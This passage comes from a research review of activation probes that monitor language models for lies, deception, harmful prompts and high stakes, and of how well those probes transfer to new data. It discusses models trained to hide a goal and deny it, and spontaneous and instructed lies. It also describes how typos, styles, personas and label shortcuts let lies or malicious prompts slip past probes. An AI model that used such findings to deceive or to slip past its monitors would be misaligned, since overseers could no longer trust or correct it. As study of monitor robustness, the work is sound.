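The pooled AUROC does not show this because it averages over all lies, and few were spontaneous (271 of 2,979 for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger). A detector that ranked every instructed lie correctly but ranked the spontaneous ones at chance would have pooled AUROCs of about 0.95 and 0.98, almost the same as the real detector's.

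Spontaneous lies might also arise in scenarios that are harder to judge. To control for this, Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how often each lie scored higher than a truthful reply to the same example, both for detectors trained on the stock replies and for detectors trained on the model's own replies.

| Detector's training data | Spontaneous lies, 8B model | Spontaneous lies, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
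| Off-policy | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| On-policy | 0.61 | 0.72 |

For instructed lies, the same measure was between 0.90 and 1.00. On-policy training seems to help with the larger model, but most of the gap remains. The check isn't decisive because, although it changed who wrote the training examples, most of the on-policy lies also followed an instruction, so the model's reason for lying changed little.

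Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard the gap as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it misses are subtle. These lies mislead by omission, euphemism or selective framing, and some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply. In one example, a religious leader asks whether donation shipments have been safe. The truthful and deceptive replies both admit, in nearly the same words, that explosive devices passed through the system undetected, and the detector scores the two replies within 0.01 of each other.

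For pairs like this, the labels may be at fault. A language model assigned them, and the study's GPT-4o judge agreed with human labels on 86% of DolusChat replies. The group of lies is so small that a few mislabelled truthful replies could make up a noticeable part of it. Labelling errors wouldn't make the detector more useful in practice, though, because human readers are also most likely to overlook subtle omissions.

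*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found much better transfer on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt gave the model a scenario and a true fact, then asked a question about it. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model to be honest, leave the fact out or make something up. In the spontaneous set, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive.

A probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. Training on instructed lies and testing on spontaneous ones gave an AUROC of 0.918 at best, compared with a ceiling of 0.981. That best result came from training at the last token of the prompt and testing on the tokens of the reply, a combination that a developer would have had little reason to choose without target data.

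Telling the types of lie apart was harder. A probe trained to distinguish honesty, fabrication and omission in instructed replies recognised 99.5% of the honest replies in the spontaneous set, but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. The probe trained on spontaneous replies classified at least 92% of each type correctly in the instructed set.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves fainter traces, so a probe that can detect them also works on more obvious lies. His labelling method may matter too. In the instructed set, each label is taken from the instruction, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting whether the prompt contains an instruction to lie. The spontaneous prompts contain no such instruction, and a language model labelled each reply afterwards, which removes that shortcut.

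It isn't clear why Luikham's probes did so much better on spontaneous lies than the detectors of Hollinsworth and colleagues. His scenarios gave the model a reason to deceive, which may have produced more blatant lies. He also used tokens from the whole reply, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the last token.

### When the labels mean different things

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a more successful transfer. Its probes were trained on false statements about the context given to the model and tested on false statements about the model itself. When models gave false answers on politically censored topics, all four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

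The exceptions show that the probes' results depend heavily on how a lie is defined. The tests included models that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. When the prompt put the user on an "enterprise" tier, the probes caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate, compared with 2% of them on the "free" tier.

Training had kept the model's free-tier behaviour close to that of the original model, and *Telling FIBS* suggests that the free-tier persona may, in a sense, "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If any false statement about the model counts as a lie, the probes missed nearly all of the lies. But if a lie must contradict what the model represents as true at the time, the free-tier denials may not be lies, in which case the probes were right not to flag them.

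Correctness can be just as hard to define. Stacey and colleagues normally labelled answers with AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether a text agrees with a reference. They also trained probes on labels from a language-model judge and tested them against AlignScore. For long answers from Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the PRR from 0.39 to −0.08, even though the training and test texts came from the same dataset. Training on AlignScore labels and testing on an unseen dataset reduced it to 0.04. A mismatch in labels can therefore lower the PRR as much as a change of dataset, and a transfer table doesn't separate the two effects.

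### From easy problems to hard ones

People can reliably label only questions they can answer, so a probe meant to check a very capable model may have to transfer from easy questions to hard ones. Mallen and Belrose (2023) built an early test of this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to judge sums correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice", but as though the first digit of the correct total were one higher when it contained "Bob".

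On Alice's sums, a probe can fit the labels by detecting either whether the sum is correct or what the model is about to answer, but these differ on Bob's sums. Mallen and Belrose trained probes on Alice's easy sums, in which the shorter number had at most two digits, and tested them on Bob's hard sums, in which it had at least four.

Averaged over 24 fine-tuned models, a difference-of-means probe predicted whether a sum was really correct with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression. The models' own answers reached 0.89 on Alice's hard sums, which gives a rough idea of how much information the models had about correctness. Moving from easy to hard sums by itself lowered AUROC only slightly.

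Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers often switched to tracking Bob's. Some probes scored very well on the source data but worse than chance on the target data, so a high source score did not guarantee transfer. The experiment covered only addition, with an error the researchers had trained into the models. The best probe's score fell to 0.74 when the prompts used a mixture of 13 templates.

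### Judging computer code

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write programs and then output a single "Yes" or "No" for whether each program was correct. They trained one linear probe to predict whether the program would pass its tests and another to predict whether the model's answer was right. The source data came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and the target data from BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks that use software libraries.

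| Property | Probed model | AUROC on LiveCodeBench | AUROC on BigCodeBench | Ceiling on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program passes | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 |
| Program passes | gpt-oss-20b | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.649 |
| Verdict is right | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 |
| Verdict is right | gpt-oss-20b | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 |

In the first row, the score drops by 0.188, but a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself (the ceiling) would have scored only 0.032 higher, so most of the drop reflects harder data. Transfer was worse in the opposite direction, where a probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.697 on LiveCodeBench against a ceiling of 0.844.

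For gpt-oss verdicts, the low ceiling leaves almost nothing to transfer, so the 0.829 on LiveCodeBench is surprising. The model's pattern of verdicts probably explains it. In one of the study's three data splits, 80% of the model's LiveCodeBench programs passed, but it accepted only 45% of all the programs. Together with its reported accuracy, these rates imply that a "Yes" was right about 89% of the time and a "No" only 27%.

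A rule that predicted every "Yes" to be correct and every "No" to be wrong would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.81. On BigCodeBench, where the two answers were about equally reliable, the same rule would score 0.47. The probe's scores of 0.83 and 0.48 are so close to these that it may have learned little more than which answer the model was about to give.

Campos and colleagues also changed only the programming language, using the same collection of contest problems in Python, C++ and Java, which is a cleaner comparison than changing the benchmark. The average AUROC of probes predicting whether a program passes fell from 0.878 to 0.790 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.859 to 0.693 for gpt-oss. A simple baseline, the probability that the model gave to "Yes", had an AUROC that barely changed, at about 0.76 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.69 for gpt-oss. After the shift, neither probe was significantly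 better than this baseline.

Campos and colleagues made the verdict probe for Qwen3-Coder more robust by restricting it to a six-dimensional part of the activation. They searched for a part that controlled the verdict, meaning that copying it from one example to another also carried over the answer. After a change of language, the restricted probe scored 0.728 and the ordinary probe scored 0.668. Random sets of six dimensions did much worse, so the gain didn't come just from using fewer dimensions. But the method gave no significant advantage on gpt-oss or for predicting whether a program passes.

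Even the scores that held up can be misleading, because a probe can do well by recognising which problems are hard. The models wrote up to ten programs per problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, every method had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64 after a change of language, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when they pooled the problems. Within the source language, a probe that read Qwen3-Coder's activations before the model had written any code did as well as one that read the finished program (0.891 and 0.886). Such a probe could help a developer decide which problems need more testing, but it would be little use for choosing the best of several solutions.

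## Testing and training probes on shifts written by language models

A developer can have a language model rewrite the examples in a dataset so that one attribute changes but the labels stay the same, instead of comparing existing datasets. The developer can then test the probe on the new examples or add them to its training data.

### How the rewriting works

The developer first chooses an attribute that varies in real use but should not affect the label, such as tone or format. Some attributes are hard to separate from the label. Sarcasm, for example, is an awkward choice for testing a lie detector, because a sarcastic speaker says false things without meaning to deceive. Other shifts are hard to produce by rewriting short examples. These include long and multi-turn inputs, which Kramár and colleagues describe as difficult for both language models and probes.

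The developer can also hold the style fixed and change only the property of interest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this for a probe that detects whether a model is processing a test or a real request. Its 16 pairs of training prompts match in style, length and topic, and differ only in wording that suggests a test or a real request. The probe could still learn a shortcut, detecting explicit mentions of a benchmark, because some of the prompts that suggest a test contain them.

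Next, a language model rewrites each example, following instructions about what to change and what to keep. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), the instructions are to make test prompts look like ordinary requests while preserving their meaning and how risky they are. The method then scores several candidate rewrites with a probe and keeps the one that scores as most like real use. This suits the method's purpose of building more realistic tests of language models, but it would bias a test of the probe itself, because the rewrites would have been chosen using the probe's own scores.

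A probe can also use the rewriting model's style as a shortcut if that model rewrites only one class. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) has this weakness. The study separates a prompt's purpose (test or real use) from its format (benchmark question or casual message). Its real requests in benchmark format are user queries from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, rewritten by the language model DeepSeek-V3. Its test questions in the same format are originals from existing benchmarks, so a probe could tell the two groups apart by recognising DeepSeek's prose. Having DeepSeek reword the benchmark questions as well would reduce this problem.

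The developer then has to check that each label still holds. Suppose the rewriting reverses the true label of a random share e of the examples in each class, but the developer keeps the old labels. A probe with a true AUROC of A will then appear to have an AUROC of

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)^2 A + e(1-e) + e^2(1-A)$$

The three terms cover pairs in which neither label, one label or both labels are wrong. For a perfect probe, they sum to 1 − e, so if 5% of the labels are wrong, the probe scores 0.95 and appears to have a small robustness problem. If the developer trains on these examples, the probe also learns from the wrong labels.

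An automatic check can compare embeddings of the original and rewritten texts, which are vectors that summarise their meaning, but *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rejects this as unreliable for its prompts. A language model can judge the rewrite, but it may miss the same subtle changes as the model that wrote it. People can also review the examples, but this limits the size of the dataset.

Finally, the developer runs the original probe on the new examples or adds some of them to its training set. After retraining, the test should use styles that were not in the training set, since otherwise a good score may show only that the probe has learned those styles. It also helps to measure the ceiling on the rewritten examples, because adding more of them may not help much if the ceiling is low.

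A large drop on reworded text therefore needs careful interpretation. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports one of the largest. Its honesty probes had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded versions of 106 held-out questions. Replacing individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. This suggests that the amount of rewording was not the main cause, because translating back and forth changes the text more.

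### Eight styles of instructed lies

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, by Sachin Kumar, tests both uses of artificial shifts. Kumar had the probed models write new answers instead of having a separate model rewrite existing ones. The probed models were four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt told the model to give either an honest or a deliberately false answer to a factual question, and then named a style. The eight styles were pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each.

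The probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the answer's last token. After training on answers written without a style instruction, they had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on similar answers. On answers in the eight styles, their average AUROC was 0.652 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.759 for 4 billion, 0.609 for 12 billion and 0.485 for 27 billion. Kumar suggests that larger models follow the style instruction more faithfully, and that this overwrites the cues the probes had learned.

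He then retrained the probes for two of the models on the plain answers plus answers in the pirate, formal, robotic and poetic styles. He tested these probes on the other four styles.

| Style absent from training | 4B, plain training | 4B, with four styles | 27B, plain training | 27B, with four styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
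| Slang | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The added styles helped, but much less than the paper suggests. It says the largest model's probe recovered from 0.485 to 0.983 on four styles, but the first score comes from layer 27 and the second from layer 34. At layer 34, the probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles, so changing the layer accounts for 0.436 of the improvement and adding the styles for 0.062. The large model's change of layer may not be the only difference between the two experiments, because the smaller model's probe trained only on plain answers also scored higher in this experiment than in the first (0.916 compared with 0.778 on the same styles).

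The result also weakens the claim that probes on larger models are more fragile, since the two models' probes did about equally well in the second experiment. A few styled examples may be most valuable for choosing a layer. Plain answers help little with that choice, because the probes scored above 0.996 on them at every layer after the first 30%.

Kumar concludes that the retrained probes probably detect that the model is working under an instruction to deceive, whether or not it actually deceives. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie or refused to. The probes, trained on plain answers, detected these about as well as the successful lies. For the largest model, the AUROCs were 0.998 and 1.000.

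Training on more styles can't rule this out, because all eight styles used the same two instructions, word for word, before the style request. A probe that detected the instruction to lie would transfer to every new style. It might still be useful for detecting an intention to deceive, but it could miss spontaneous lies, as Hollinsworth and colleagues' detectors mostly did.

The check for successful lies was also crude. A program searched each answer for the reference answer and counted the lie as successful if it found no match. One answer correctly said that the musical *South Pacific* takes place during World War II, but the program counted it as a lie because the reference answer was "WWII".

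### Rewording that lowers the ceiling

Adding rewritten examples can help only if the probed model's activations still separate the two classes in the new wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with over 2,000 probes on ten models from four families, using simple true and false statements and answers to questions from three benchmarks.

Rule-based software made most of their changes. It added typos and stray punctuation, negated statements, and reordered clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. A machine-translation model produced French and Spanish versions. The researchers trained and tested a new probe on each changed dataset, so their scores are upper limits and don't measure how well a probe transfers to new data.

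They measured how unfamiliar a text was to a model by its perplexity. For a text with tokens u_1 to u_N, this is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity.

Probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the simple statements in their original wording, but AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The same happened with the other datasets and most of the models. The decline was steepest for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, and almost absent for Gemma-3-4B.

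Unfamiliarity does not explain every drop in score. Translation, for example, lowered the scores without raising perplexity. Negation had almost no effect on the retrained probes, so the failures on negated statements that Levinstein and Herrmann found seem to come from poor transfer. If so, adding negated examples to the training set is a sensible remedy.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is itself brittle. Their evidence does not establish this, because their probes read only the last token of each statement and the information may have remained at other tokens. They also did not test natural paraphrases, noting that it is hard to automate paraphrasing that preserves the meaning while making the text unfamiliar enough.

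### Ordinary typing errors

The typing-error study by David and colleagues shows how much the choice of token can matter. The study used fixed rules to edit messages, such as replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, changing the final punctuation mark or capitalising the wrong letter. An average of 3.3 such edits per message lowered the malicious-prompt probe's detection rate by 12 points, as described earlier.

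To check that the errors didn't change users' intent, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare three models' responses to clean and misspelled prompts. It judged that the model had interpreted both prompts as the same request in 94.6% of 594 pairs, including those from a harsher test with an error in every second word. With only the lighter edits, the figure was 96% to 100% for each group of prompts.

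A single error rotated the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The effect on later tokens fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens. The probe read the last token of the user's message, and the rules placed most errors near the end, where they could affect the probe most.

David and colleagues compared three remedies. The first was to train the probe on misspelled messages, each with a random combination of errors, largely of the same kinds as those in the test. This reduced the loss from 12 points to 3.7. The second was to have the probe read more of the message. The three types of probe that read every token lost at most 0.5 points.

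The third remedy kept the single-token probe but added a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the message. The researchers retrained the probe to read the end of that passage, where the effects of the errors had mostly faded. The monitor then discarded the passage, so it did not affect the model's reply. This remedy reduced the loss to 0.6 points and raised the detection rate on clean messages from 97.4% to 99.3%. Training on altered examples was the least effective of the three remedies.

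### Lies told in character

Personas are a harder test because they change which answers the model gives as true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski and colleagues, has a dataset of 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Starting from a few human-written questions, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and refined questions that each persona would answer contrary to established fact.

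Three probed models (Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) then answered each question once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. A language-model judge filtered the answers, and the first author reviewed them by hand. Review and balancing reduced the set from 1,630 questions to 1,486, leaving 8,916 answers.

Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the persona. Someone who thinks an actor speaking in character isn't lying would label these answers differently. But the definition makes sense for a monitor meant to protect users from false information, whatever the reason for it.

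In the basic version of the test, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows an assistant prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers removed this shortcut by placing the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. They compared eight earlier truth and lie probes, a chat-format version of one of them, and their own new probe. The table shows AUROCs for some of these probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

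| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
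| The same kinds of statement plus forced wrong answers (the new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When the researchers instead placed both answers after the assistant prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991, so the low scores in the middle column are not simply due to the model reading an answer it would not have given.

The last column comes from one of three tests for specific shortcuts. In this test, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. For example, a question might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, with "(13)" as the true answer and "[11]" as the false one. Most of the probes scored far below 0.5, so they were largely detecting whether an answer followed the instruction. In another test, the false answer is the one to which the model assigns a higher probability, and in the third, it matches a character's stated belief.

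The new probe's training set includes questions for which the prompt requires a wrong answer. In one example, the instruction is always to say "No" and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The set includes both "Yes" and "No" as replies, and "Yes" counts as honest. Adding these examples, which came from a simple template, raised the obedience score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the score with a shared persona prompt from 0.885 to about 0.98. As in the earlier worked example, the probe improved because the added examples contradict the shortcut.

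The new probe's perfect scores on the shortcut tests are not surprising, because its training data targets the same shortcuts. The persona results are better evidence. The probe's average AUROC was at least 0.900 on both versions of that test for all three models. It still had trouble with some fictional characters, such as the wizard, for which its AUROC on Gemma 3 was 0.693 with the shared prompt.

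### Whether artificial shifts predict natural ones

An artificial test would be most useful if probes that passed it also tended to work on new data from real use. There is little direct evidence that they do, and the persona study gives reason for doubt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three shortcut tests but only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a persona prompt. Another earlier probe scored 0.257 and 0.001 on two of the shortcut tests but 0.916 with the shared prompt.

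The other earlier probes show no clear relationship either. Across these nine probes (counting the chat version), the rank correlation between the average on the shortcut tests and the score with a shared prompt is −0.17 for Llama, 0.25 for Gemma 3 and −0.23 for Gemma 4. The persona test is also artificial, so even success on one artificial shift is weak evidence of success on another.

David and colleagues also ran the leave-one-dataset-out tests described earlier, so we can compare their typing-error results with results on more natural shifts. The table shows how many percentage points of detection each probe lost to typing errors, and its mean AUROC on the seven left-out datasets that contained both malicious and harmless messages.

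| Probe | Points lost with a few errors | Points lost with errors in every second word | AUROC on left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 | 6.9 | 0.814 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.863 |
| MLP, all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 | 0.844 |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.918 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.879 |

The lighter test, with a few errors, correctly identified the weakest probe, but the MLP probe, which did best on it, came fourth on the left-out datasets. The top three probes ranked in the same order on the harsher test as on the left-out datasets. This weakly suggests that harsher tests are more informative, but the evidence covers only five probes for one model, and scores varied widely between datasets.

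On the seven left-out datasets, adding the fixed passage after the message raised the detection rate for malicious messages without typing errors from 38.9% to 47.2%, so a remedy designed for typing errors also helped with new data. But the probe still missed more than half of these messages. It was also no longer nearly immune to typing errors, which lowered the detection rate by 4.5 points with the passage and 3.5 points without it. These two drops are hard to compare because a probe that detects fewer malicious messages to begin with has fewer detections to lose.

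Deliberate attacks are a separate problem, because a probe that stays accurate under ordinary variation may still fail when someone searches for inputs that defeat it.

Kumar tested the deception probes retrained on four styles only on the plain and styled answers, so it remains unknown whether learning to ignore a style such as pirate talk helps a probe detect a different kind of lie. He could have tested this directly on his two other deception datasets, where the largest model's probe trained on plain answers scored only 0.460 and 0.147.

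## Pruning the training set

Pruning means removing examples from the training set by a stated rule. It requires no new text, so it avoids the risk that a rewriting model changes the labels or adds its own style. But it can only change the mix of examples a developer already has, so it can't supply harmless text about weapons, for example, if the source data contains none.

### Four rules for removing examples

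Each of the common rules is aimed at a different fault in the data, and each also costs the developer some useful examples.

| Examples removed | Fault the rule should correct | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Those with doubtful labels | Wrong labels | Borderline cases, which show where the boundary lies |
| Those a word-count classifier already solves | Telltale words that go with the label | Clear cases, since a word like "crisis" is often real evidence |
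| Those that are too easy or too hard | Repetitive obvious cases (easy) or undetected wrong labels (hard) | The exceptions to a shortcut, if the rule removes hard examples |
| Those from over-represented groups | A correlation between the group and the label | Most of the data, if one group is small |

Wrong labels do less damage than one might expect if they are random. Suppose the two classes are the same size and a random share e of the labels in each is wrong. The difference between the class averages, which sets the direction of a difference-of-means probe, then becomes

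$$(1-e)\mu_+ + e\mu_- - \left[(1-e)\mu_- + e\mu_+\right] = (1-2e)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the true class averages. With 10% of labels wrong, the vector is 20% shorter but points the same way, so apart from sampling noise the probe ranks texts as before. Systematic errors are worse. If the labeller tends to mark informal texts as harmful, the vector turns towards informality. Unfortunately, a labeller with a consistent bias may also be confident, in which case a rule based on its doubts won't find the errors.

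Removing easy examples has little effect on logistic regression, because texts it already classifies confidently have little influence on the fit, but it can greatly change the direction of a difference-of-means probe. Removing hard examples is riskier for both, because they may be the few that contradict a shortcut, as in the earlier worked example.

Balancing groups is the most direct way to counter a known shortcut, but the size of the smallest group limits how much data is left. Suppose the 50 exceptions among that example's 1,000 texts are split evenly between harmful and harmless. Deleting texts until all four combinations of label and style are equally common would leave only 100 texts, 25 of each. Giving the rare combinations more weight achieves the same balance without deleting anything, although the probe still has only 50 exceptions to learn from.

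### The filter behind the high-stakes probes

McKenzie and colleagues applied two of these rules to the training data for their high-stakes probes. When they first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too heavily on particular words, so they changed how they generated the messages and then filtered the output.

To remove doubtful labels, they had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each message from 1 to 10 and its own confidence on the same scale. They dropped every message with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They labelled the remaining messages low-stakes if they scored 1 to 3 and high-stakes if they scored 8 to 10. In one ambiguous message, the writer argued for disclosing an error to protect "our integrity" but gave no sign of what the error was.

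To remove telltale words, they trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word appears in a text. They identified the words it relied on most and removed the messages containing the most misleading of these words. Words that predicted high stakes included "safety", "crisis" and "emergency", while "minor", "simple" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes.

This classifier labeled 88.9% of the training data correctly, so the rule has to remove far fewer messages than the classifier gets right. Removing all of them would leave about 890 of the roughly 8,000 messages in the dataset, all with words that point to the wrong class. A probe trained on those messages could learn the same shortcut in reverse.

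The description of the filter doesn't give how many messages each step removed. Losing messages matters less when the data is synthetic, because a developer can generate replacements, and the whole dataset took only about three hours to produce. But GPT-4o wrote the messages in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with instructions to make them as similar as possible, and a filter that judges messages one at a time can remove one message of a pair and keep the other.

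Neither the paper's supplementary experiments nor its appendix on the data compares probes trained with and without the filter, but there is some indirect evidence of the filter's effect. The probe did much better on the evaluation datasets than a classifier trained on word statistics from the same messages, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary. But it had also learned to associate some words with the label. It classed a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its answer when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes made it class high-stakes messages as low-stakes. Both "emergency" and "minor" were on the bag-of-words classifier's list, so the filter had not removed their link with the label, and without a comparison nobody can tell whether the filter had weakened that link.

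McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous cases from the test sets, again dropping examples with stakes scores of 4 to 7 or low-confidence ratings. The paper gives the confidence cut-off as 6 in one place and 8 in another. Removing these cases makes the labels more trustworthy but the test easier than real traffic, where a monitor has to score every message.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a probe ranks a high-stakes message above a low-stakes one 95% of the time when both are clear, 80% of the time when one is ambiguous, and 60% of the time when both are ambiguous. If a quarter of the messages in each class are ambiguous, the AUROC is 0.87. Removing the ambiguous messages from the test set raises it to 0.95 with no change to the probe.

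People disagreed about some examples in the filtered test sets, even though GPT-4o had classed them as unambiguous. The researchers rated 20 examples from each evaluation dataset, with two people rating each one. When they converted the ratings to high or low stakes, the two raters agreed with each other 78% of the time and with GPT-4o 87% of the time. On Aya Redteaming, a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, the two raters agreed only 58% of the time, partly because many cases depend on cultural knowledge.

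### A test that found no effect

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) tests filtering more directly, using probes for three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. One filter dropped the examples that a bag-of-words classifier could most easily separate. The other rebalanced the mix of conversation shapes, a version of the rule about over-represented groups.

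Checkervarty applied the filters to 43 series of training sets and fitted 1,080 probes. On average, the word filter changed AUROC by −0.0001 (± 0.0024) and the shape filter by +0.0021 (± 0.0028). These margins rule out an average gain as large as 0.01. No property of a dataset predicted whether filtering would help.

The evaluation should also have exposed some word-based shortcuts. All the test sets for instruction-following, and three of the four for harmful replies, pair the same user message with a good and a bad reply, so a probe that relied on words in the user's message would score at chance on these sets.

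However, the training sets were unusual because they came from red-teaming. A language model wrote conversations intended to fool the probe, and a second model judged which ones succeeded. Each successful attempt was then paired with a minimally edited copy that belonged to the opposite class. The two versions share most of their words, so much of the correlation between words and labels was probably gone before any filtering. The standard red-teaming procedure also drops the 20% of successful attempts that a bag-of-words classifier predicts best, and it isn't clear whether the comparison started before or after that step.

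The null result therefore suggests that a developer who already builds closely matched pairs gains little from filtering them again. It doesn't show that the high-stakes filter was useless. A word filter might have more to correct in data like GPT-4o's first attempts at high-stakes messages, which had a strong vocabulary shortcut.

The same study gives reason to doubt that filtering by confidence catches most bad labels. One of the high-stakes test sets, ToolACE, contains conversations in which a model calls software tools, and it had passed through the GPT-4o filter. When Claude Opus 5 audited the contested examples, it rejected about a fifth of the labels. Yet probes trained on the test sets' own labels averaged an AUROC of 0.98 across ToolACE and the other three high-stakes sets. Many of the disputed labels must therefore follow a pattern that a probe can learn, as one would expect from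 a confident labeller with consistent quirks.

### Finding shortcuts by inspecting a probe

A developer who knows what the shortcut is can choose a better remedy than a general filter. One way to find the shortcut is to look at what a trained probe responds to.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, did this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features, or latents, from the many thousands it has learned. People can often work out what a latent represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

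To detect harmful requests, the team took harmful examples from HarmBench, a collection of requests for testing safeguards, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and questions. They looked for latents that differed most between the two classes. One of the best responded to question marks, because some Alpaca examples were questions while every harmful example was an instruction. The datasets also differed in formatting; for example, some prompts ended in brackets.

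Smith and colleagues normalised the formatting before training their final probes. An ordinary linear probe then had an AUROC of 0.999 on different datasets with new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They presume the probe would have transferred less well without this cleaning, but give no score for the original data, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

Editing the text in this way removes no examples. Deleting all the questions from Alpaca would also have broken the link between question marks and harmlessness, but it would have left no questions in the training data, and chatbots receive many. Adding harmful questions would avoid that problem.

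Smith and colleagues point out that, because the fault is in the data, the developer can find it with a sparse autoencoder for a smaller model before training a probe on a larger one. The developer therefore doesn't need an autoencoder for the probed model itself.

Ordinary probes can reveal the same faults. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A single sparse-autoencoder latent that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The probes read the last token, and the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. When the researchers ran an ordinary logistic-regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it too was most active on punctuation. A developer could trim the ends of these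 texts instead of pruning the dataset, which would discard a large part of one class.

The same approach exposed wrong labels in CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues read the sentences that were labeled grammatical but that a probe scored as ungrammatical. Most really were ungrammatical, whether the probe used a logistic regression or a latent. They then had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote contradicted 25% of the labels. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13% of labels, so some of the 25% may be mistakes by the models.

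Several classifiers trained on the original labels had about the same overall accuracy when tested against the vote. But on the sentences where the vote contradicted the original label, the classifier that read a single latent did better than logistic regression on the full activation, probably because it had far fewer weights with which to learn the labellers' habits.

Someone still has to read the examples where the probe and the label disagree before deleting any, because some may be correctly labelled exceptions to a shortcut the probe has learned.

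Kantamneni and colleagues didn't retrain a probe on the corrected data in their main experiments, so there is no before-and-after comparison. The high-stakes filter and the cleaning by Smith and colleagues also lack one. There is little direct evidence that pruning improves transfer, and the one controlled comparison described here found no effect.

### Choosing examples for fine-tuned models

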